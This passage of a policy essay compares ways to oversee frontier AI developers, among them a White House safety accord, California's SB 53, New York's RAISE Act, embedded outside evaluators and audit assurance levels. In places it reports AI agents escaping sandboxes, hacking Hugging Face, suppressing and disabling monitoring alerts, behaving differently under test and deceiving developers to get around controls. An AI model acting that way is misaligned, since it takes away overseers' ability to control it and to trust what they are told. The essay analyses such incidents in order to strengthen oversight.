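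The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes almost all of the one-page text, which calls for four layers of "controls and audits". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The text has no penalties and originally had no deadlines. Asked whether it was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding.

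Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Amodei, who had been calling for slower development, told reporters it was only "a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judged the accord a positive step "in many ways" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

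People who favour self-policing see advantages in the accord's loose wording. A company can hire any independent auditor or evaluator without waiting for a government to license the profession, and it can redesign its controls as its models change. *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post critical of the accord, argues that the wording is loose because the companies gave up so little. According to the post, every frontier developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight.

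The administration then set up a task force on AI. In October it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. On December 3, task force members met the signatories and agreed on dates for all four layers, Reuters reported, citing a White House statement.

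| Layer | What the accord asks for | What the companies agreed on December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
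| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports and see that the company fixes any problems | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has acted. But a company can meet the deadline for an auditor before the auditor has examined anything, and Reuters' account does not specify what the minimum standards must contain.

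### If a company misses a date

The main objection to the accord is that nothing happens to a company that misses a deadline. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'*. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, said in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) that large technology companies' attempts at it had been "a proven failure". Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris call but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

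Defenders can reply that a public promise with a date has some force even without a penalty. On January 1, a journalist, customer or senator can ask each company to name its auditor. A company with no answer would embarrass itself and the president who signed the accord. It would also strengthen the case for a compulsory rule, when Democrats are about to take control of Congress and both parties have AI bills in circulation. The threat of such a rule is probably stronger than the threat of losing customers, many of whom will never ask who audits their chatbot.

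A second reply is that the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor would be taking a legal risk. The agency was already investigating AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for unfair or deceptive conduct. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, which is studying how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan adds in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that liability under consumer-protection law extends to what autonomous agents do.

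The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also ordered a review of the FTC's earlier investigations and orders, to keep them from unduly burdening innovation, according to DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. The FTC then set aside an order that had penalised Rytr, the developer of an AI writing tool, because customers might use the tool to produce fake reviews. But a false statement about an auditor would be the company's own deception, and the FTC still pursues companies that allegedly deceive people about their AI products.

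A missed deadline is harder to punish than a false statement. A company that admits it has not hired an auditor may have broken its word without deceiving anyone, and a board committee that only "aims" to meet by January 31 can miss the date without making that statement false. Lawyers who worry about an FTC case may therefore advise companies to promise less, or more vaguely. Even a firm promise is hard to enforce if outsiders can't tell whether the company kept it. They can check fairly easily whether a company has named an auditor, but they can't tell whether its internal controls work unless the company, or someone with access to it, gives them evidence.

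## The case for compulsory disclosure

A government can order a company to provide evidence about its safety controls. Supporters of compulsory disclosure think governments should do this before they try to decide how developers must build or test their models. Legislators who don't yet know which precautions work could learn from what companies report, and customers and researchers could compare companies' precautions. The law can also require a company to follow the safety plan it publishes, and a company that doesn't may end up in court.

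California chose compulsory disclosure after rejecting a stricter approach. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier AI. They published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Its near-term priorities, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, were transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Senator Scott Wiener then rewrote SB 53, a bill already before the legislature, to follow the report's advice.

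The report called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to carrying out the policy, explains the reasoning. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so lawmakers trust them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. This is supposed to ease the choice between writing rules early and waiting for evidence. A reporting duty is a fairly light burden if the danger turns out to be small, and it gives officials a head start if the danger turns out to be large.

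The Carnegie guide draws on people who know the subject well, some of whom now have a stake in it. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI. Another writer works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports.

Support also comes from people who are usually wary of regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois and calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure may also be what a legislature will pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international proposals up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. But laws that mirror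 industry practice may not change much.

### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later training of the same model. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many.

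A developer counts as "large", and has the full set of duties, only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded startup with no products could therefore build an extremely capable model and have only light duties. From January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

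A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company may black out trade secrets and sensitive security details if it explains why, and it must keep the full text for five years.

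SB 53 requires a company to follow its safety framework only until the company changes it. The company then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public may learn of a weaker safeguard several weeks after the company adopted it.

A developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. The report must give basic facts, such as what the model is for and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A prototype that stays inside the company needs no public report. Summaries of risk from internal use go confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

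Loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone. Harm of the kind that the law defines as catastrophic also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count even if nobody gets hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

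The provision on deception is the most relevant to extinction. In Cotra's story of Magma, the model deceives its evaluators long before it harms anyone. But the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased, and it has reasons to decide that the risk hasn't. OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether it had to report this to the state depends on whether the agents used deception and how dangerous that was. The public can't obtain such reports, so outsiders can't find out from the state whether OpenAI filed one.

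California's law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined. In the Hugging Face case, the developer's lawyers might have argued that it discovered its loss of control on July 20, when it found the stolen credentials. A prosecutor might have argued for June 27, when a security tool flagged the agents' activity, which would have made the deadline more than three weeks earlier.

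A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a materially false or misleading statement, or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

These are small sums for the companies. The safeguard in the earlier hypothetical example cost $5 billion a year, and a developer would have to commit 5,000 violations at the maximum penalty to owe that much. A violation can hurt a company in other ways, such as by alarming its customers or investors, but the fine alone would rarely justify an expensive precaution.

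An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, which would have given a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly. The final version only requires developers to explain how they use third parties, so it relies much more on trust than on verification. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

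### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After the industry lobbied against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version based on California's law, without the ban and with much lower penalties. She signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

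| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Full duties apply to | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | The same, except universities doing academic research |
| Safety framework | Describe the company's approach | Describe its measures "in detail" |
| Change to the framework | Publish within 30 days, with reasons | The same |
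| Report on a new model | By the time of release | The same |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | The same |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First annual report by the state | 2027 | 2028 |
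| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's new office may matter more than its shorter deadline, the most visible difference from California's law. Large developers will pay for the office, so the state should have staff whose main job is to read what the companies send. The shorter deadline could also help California. A company that has to explain an incident to New York within three days has little reason to wait another twelve before telling California. In November, advisers to Newsom proposed cutting California's deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in a survey of the state laws.

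### One incident under both laws

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, an AI agent doing routine work inside a large California-based developer gets past its limits and disrupts a New York hospital's computers. Two patients are injured. On March 3, the developer discovers what happened.

If more patients are still in danger, the company has until March 4 to alert an authority that can help. Its report to New York is due on March 6 and its report to California on March 18. The California report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or federal officials. But SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to demand the agent's logs or order the company to switch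 the agent off.

The public may learn nothing from any of this for ten months. California's next annual summary would come out in January 2028, and it would count the incident among others without naming the company. The hospital or a journalist might well reveal the incident sooner, and the attorney general could investigate. The company might also disclose it voluntarily, as OpenAI did a day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach. A confidential report is most useful when a company would otherwise keep quiet, because it informs at least one official.

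If the hospital's backup system had worked and nobody had been hurt, neither state would require an incident report unless the agent had deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. Yet the agent would have revealed the same fault, and near misses are likely to be much more common than injuries. A policy meant to produce evidence therefore needs a reporting threshold well below the level of harm that legislators want to prevent. The evidence-first argument supports a broader law than either state has passed.

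### The first year

California was not fully ready when SB 53 took effect. In early 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had published contact details for incident reports but had not released its official reporting system, according to Mondaq. The state's first annual summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027. It will cover only incidents that companies or members of the public reported and the office reviewed, so it can't give a full count. The summaries of risk from internal use will remain confidential. Much of the evidence SB 53 produces is therefore available to officials but not to outside researchers who might find a problem in it.

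Safety frameworks are easier to find, since companies must post them online, but they are weak evidence that the law changed anything, because the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. The legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is about the kind of conduct that SB 53 was meant to deter. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. But the first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply whether or not the breach counts as a critical safety incident. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reported. It is also seeking penalties of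 $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). That is far below the maximum under SB 53, though the total would depend on how many violations a court counted.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and its efforts to work constructively with the attorney general's office. But the state alleges, though no court has ruled on this, that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

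The dispute gives supporters of compulsory disclosure some of their best evidence. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On September 16, OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", which is much broader than its duty under SB 53. But OpenAI wrote the policy after a scandal and could narrow it once people stop paying attention.

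### Vague promises and false ones

A company required to report on its own safety will tend to report what flatters it. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. It also questioned whether a law built around disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk.

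Supporters can answer that SB 53 makes it illegal to lie, but this ban is easier to enforce against specific statements than vague ones. If a developer's framework says the company "takes biological risk seriously", a court would struggle to find that false. But timesheets could prove that a developer broke a promise to have outside biologists spend 200 hours before each release trying to extract dangerous help from the model. The specific promise is far more useful to the public, but it also exposes the developer to far more legal risk.

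A phrase such as "continuous monitoring" can also obscure who or what is doing the monitoring. According to Johnson, the evaluation group METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, whereas a reader might reasonably imagine a person doing it.

The law puts some limits on vagueness. A company can't skip any of the ten topics, and New York will require detail. A thin framework may also look bad beside a rival's precise one, if customers or reporters compare them. Comparison would be easier if states specified the measurements companies must report. Ziosi and colleagues list the right level of detail among the design choices California still has to make.

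SB 53 excuses a false statement only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company could therefore break the law by falsely claiming that a weak test ruled out a danger, even if the executive who made the claim believed it. Nor can a company avoid a bad result by skipping a test it promised in its framework, since failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

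A violation can be punished only if someone discovers it. If a company runs ten tests and summarises only the nine that went well, its report may be misleading, but an outsider could not distinguish it from an honest report on nine tests. The attorney general would need a leak, a protected whistleblower or internal records to tell the difference. The threat of punishment is therefore strongest against precise lies that leave a paper trail and weakest against omissions. Even so, when colleagues want to cut a promised test, a safety team can now warn them that cutting it would be illegal.

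Gathering evidence first also assumes that there is enough time to act on it. California's first annual summary of incidents is due 15 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If the 18-month race in Gan's model had begun on the day of the signing, the summary would arrive with three months left and three quarters of the danger still to come. Slower progress would give legislators several years of reports to learn from. Annual reports would also be a slow way to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Ziosi and colleagues, who themselves call SB 53 a first step, think California will have to prepare for this.

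## The case for independent evaluators and auditors

Supporters of outside checks want people who don't work for an AI company to examine what it keeps private and publish their conclusions. A company that ran ten safety tests but reported only nine would find it harder to hide the tenth from someone who could read the test logs and talk to the staff. Evaluators test a model or investigate how it behaves, while auditors check the company's claims and practices against a standard.

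In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that developers have good reasons to keep many details secret, and add that most outsiders would need an expert to interpret them anyway. Companies in other industries already show confidential records to financial auditors and product-testing laboratories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for giving outside evaluators access: some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, so they have a stake in the idea as well as experience of it.

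Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. METR (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a version without some of its safeguards, showed METR the model's written reasoning, and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. Twelve days after the post, OpenAI's agents began escaping their sandbox. The prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was not among the models METR listed.

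Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while its developer uses it internally. How much harm it does depends partly on how the company monitors it and how staff respond to an alarm, and testing the model alone can't measure either. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, which works inside a developer for a period.

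### What an auditor would check

Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Loss of control would come under unintended behaviour. For each kind, the auditor would verify the company's claims, then compare the company's conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

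The auditor would examine the whole company as well as individual models, to avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. An auditor might approve a well-behaved public model while a more dangerous prototype runs inside the company. An accurate finding can go out of date when the company gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model may refuse dangerous requests in a chat but become unsafe when software lets it carry out a long chain of actions. A company may also guard its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

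Auditors would need to know how the company makes decisions and uses its computing hardware, as well as how its models behave. Suppose a developer's chips could do 100 units of work in a month, and its records of training, research and customer use account for 80. The missing 20 might reflect idle chips or poor record-keeping, but they could also have gone to a training run the auditor doesn't know about. An auditor who sees only the models the company chooses to show would not know about the gap.

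If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and his co-authors think the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An auditor might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine a new model or serious accident when it happens, and use software to watch for daily changes.

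### How sure an auditor can be

*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so a company could in principle get a bad report at a high assurance level.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and a few internal documents | The auditor found no sign of a particular dangerous ability in the time available | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
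| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to a model's internals, samples of logs, incident records and interviews across the company | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its own release procedure for this model | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
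| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | The company is keeping to an agreed restriction, even if it is trying hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ in how likely an auditor is to catch the company that hides its tenth test. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and would probably miss the omission. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests. If it picks three of the ten at random, it has only a 30% chance of repeating the bad one, but it may learn from the logs that the company ran ten. If the company also deleted the log, the auditor could easily miss the test, because AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone.

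Cost is not much of an obstacle for a large developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. California's full duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million. Even $5 million would be 1% of that threshold, and a far smaller share of the biggest companies' revenue.

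The harder problem is that AAL-3 and AAL-4 don't exist yet. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Until then, they recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also said the higher levels suit more worrying dangers and companies with strong incentives to cut corners. Existential risk in a race between developers fits both descriptions. For now, auditors can catch carelessness fairly well, but they can't give much assurance against a developer determined to hide something.

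### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in an essay that AI companies embed outside evaluators. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models work. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may describe these removals in general terms and say whether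 it agrees with them. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues.

METR is the only evaluator with such broad rights. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, including the biosafety group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce test AI models and the methods developers use to check them. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The blog thezvi quotes the terms at length. The terms mention reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training.

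| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems; staff approved by OpenAI | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
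| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including any that OpenAI's own tests missed | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | Findings, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
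| Goodfire | Faults that appear inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a broader study of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but haven't settled what it will cover.

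Apollo's terms on publication are the most detailed. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence that supports one. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights. They help readers recognise a weak conclusion, but they don't supply the missing evidence.

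Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it, although OpenAI might ask to black out the details. If the logs are outside the agreed scope and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said, and they may not be able to tell whether the matter was trivial or alarming.

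### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the four groups would see "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, added that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that OpenAI expects to "deepen these relationships over time". Assessors can ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI also says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls only for an external auditor or evaluator and doesn't mention employee-like access.

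Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. He called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalled watching outside auditors bargain with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and said "nobody had a good answer" when he asked colleagues why anyone needed to bargain after Altman's promise.

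These three knew the work firsthand, though losing their jobs may have led them to judge OpenAI harshly. thezvi reports that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the firings were right, remaining employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything awkward.

The terms mostly support the critics. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to interview staff. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, a rule that ordinary employees do not work under. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI itself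 acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

A developer has good reasons for some limits on access. Each additional person with broad access could leak secrets, and internal messages contain much that is unrelated to safety. But Anthropic faces the same problem and gave six METR staff far broader access a month earlier, which makes it hard for a direct competitor to argue that such access is impossible.

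The agreements are still better than what came before. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that often left out key details. Six people who spend four months at OpenAI can learn far more. But by December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) was reporting that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the project, and that Nightingale's researchers warned Apollo might not reach a definitive finding.

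None of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies and commitments, as thezvi points out. Checking this is one of an auditor's main jobs, and California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of failing to do it. OpenAI has hired evaluators to study particular questions about its models, but nobody to audit the company as a whole.

### Who picks and pays

An auditor that depends on the company it judges for income has a conflict of interest. Suppose an auditor has five clients, each paying it $1 million a year. If it publishes a damning report, it may lose a fifth of its income at once, and the other four clients may start looking for a more lenient auditor. It may not suffer for years if it writes a mild report that misses a danger. Financial auditors face the same temptation, but a large accounting firm has so many clients that it can afford to lose one. Only a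 handful of companies develop frontier AI, so an auditor that specialises in them can't easily spread its income across many clients.

An evaluator that charges nothing still depends on the developer for access, and a developer that disliked its last report can offer less access next time or choose someone else. The developer can also try to buy the evaluator. According to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but most small organisations would find it hard to ignore the possibility of such an offer while writing about the company that might make it.

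Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and use standard contracts, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. Other remedies would have someone other than the developer choose or pay the auditor.

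| Remedy | How it helps | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The state assigns an auditor to each developer | The developer can't shop for a lenient one | Officials may not know who is competent, and the developer may still control access |
| The state licenses auditors | A careless or dishonest auditor can lose its right to work | Someone has to check the auditors' work |
| Developers pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors | No auditor loses income by criticising a company | Developers may lobby to keep the fund small |

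A field experiment on pollution audits in India suggests that assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common pool, and checking their work can together make their reports more truthful.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the most ambitious design for licences with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In their design, the government sets targets, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators to meet them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the targets.

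Having private regulators compete for clients under government oversight could let regulation keep up with the technology without a large government staff. It works best when failures are frequent enough to count, as with data breaches. The government can't wait for an extinction to find out which regulators are failing, so it would need to judge them by near misses or the quality of their tests. Competition could then favour whichever regulator asked least of its clients while looking rigorous.

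An early version of California's SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injury or property damage. That protection would have given developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but also a reason to prefer a lenient certifier, since they would get the same protection for less work.

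Another California bill, AB 1405, is narrower. It would create a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by them. The register would help a developer's customers find out who an auditor is, but it wouldn't require the developer to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 does require audits, every year from 2028. If developers can choose their own auditors, this requirement also guarantees business for lenient ones, so the rules on auditors' independence will matter at least as much as the requirement to be audited.

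Auditors also need a standard to judge against. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry standards body, which could spare auditors from judging each developer by its own framework. However, developers would supply much of the expertise and might write standards they already met. Brundage and his co-authors would add a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit's standards would need government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

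### When an auditor finds a problem

An independent auditor can't make a company fix anything, even with full access. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

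Suppose an auditor discovers on Monday that a developer's monitoring misses a tenth of what its agents do, and the developer plans to release a new model on Friday. The auditor can tell the developer's managers, who may delay the release, fix the fault afterwards or decide that the missing tenth doesn't matter. The auditor can also publish the finding, but if the contract lets the developer review the text first, readers may see it only after the release. The White House Accord relies on an internal team and a board committee to get such problems fixed, and both belong to the company.

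A law could make someone outside the company responsible for acting on an evaluator's findings. It might require the developer to correct a serious fault by a set date, or require that the full report go to an official who can stop the release. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would embed outside evaluators in frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast asks whether a Democratic House would pair audits with mandatory fixes when models fail.

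Bogen and her colleagues also warn that such rules could become "regulatory moats" that protect established companies from newcomers. A $1 million audit is trivial for OpenAI but a serious expense for a startup with $10 million. A revenue threshold would spare most startups, but like California's law, it would also exempt well-funded ones with little revenue.

Even without a law, an audit can put some pressure on a developer if buyers and insurers act on it. A bank might refuse to buy a model with a bad report, or an insurer might charge its developer more. Brundage and his co-authors want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, so a developer that refused one would lose the contract. These buyers and insurers will act on a finding only if ignoring it could cost them money.

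## The case for liability and insurance

A developer that must pay for the harm its models do has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator or auditor has thought of. If a law requires a monitoring system, a developer can comply by installing one that barely works. But a developer that expects to pay $5 billion if its agents attack a stranger has to ask whether the system would catch the attack, and whether some other precaution would do more for the same money.

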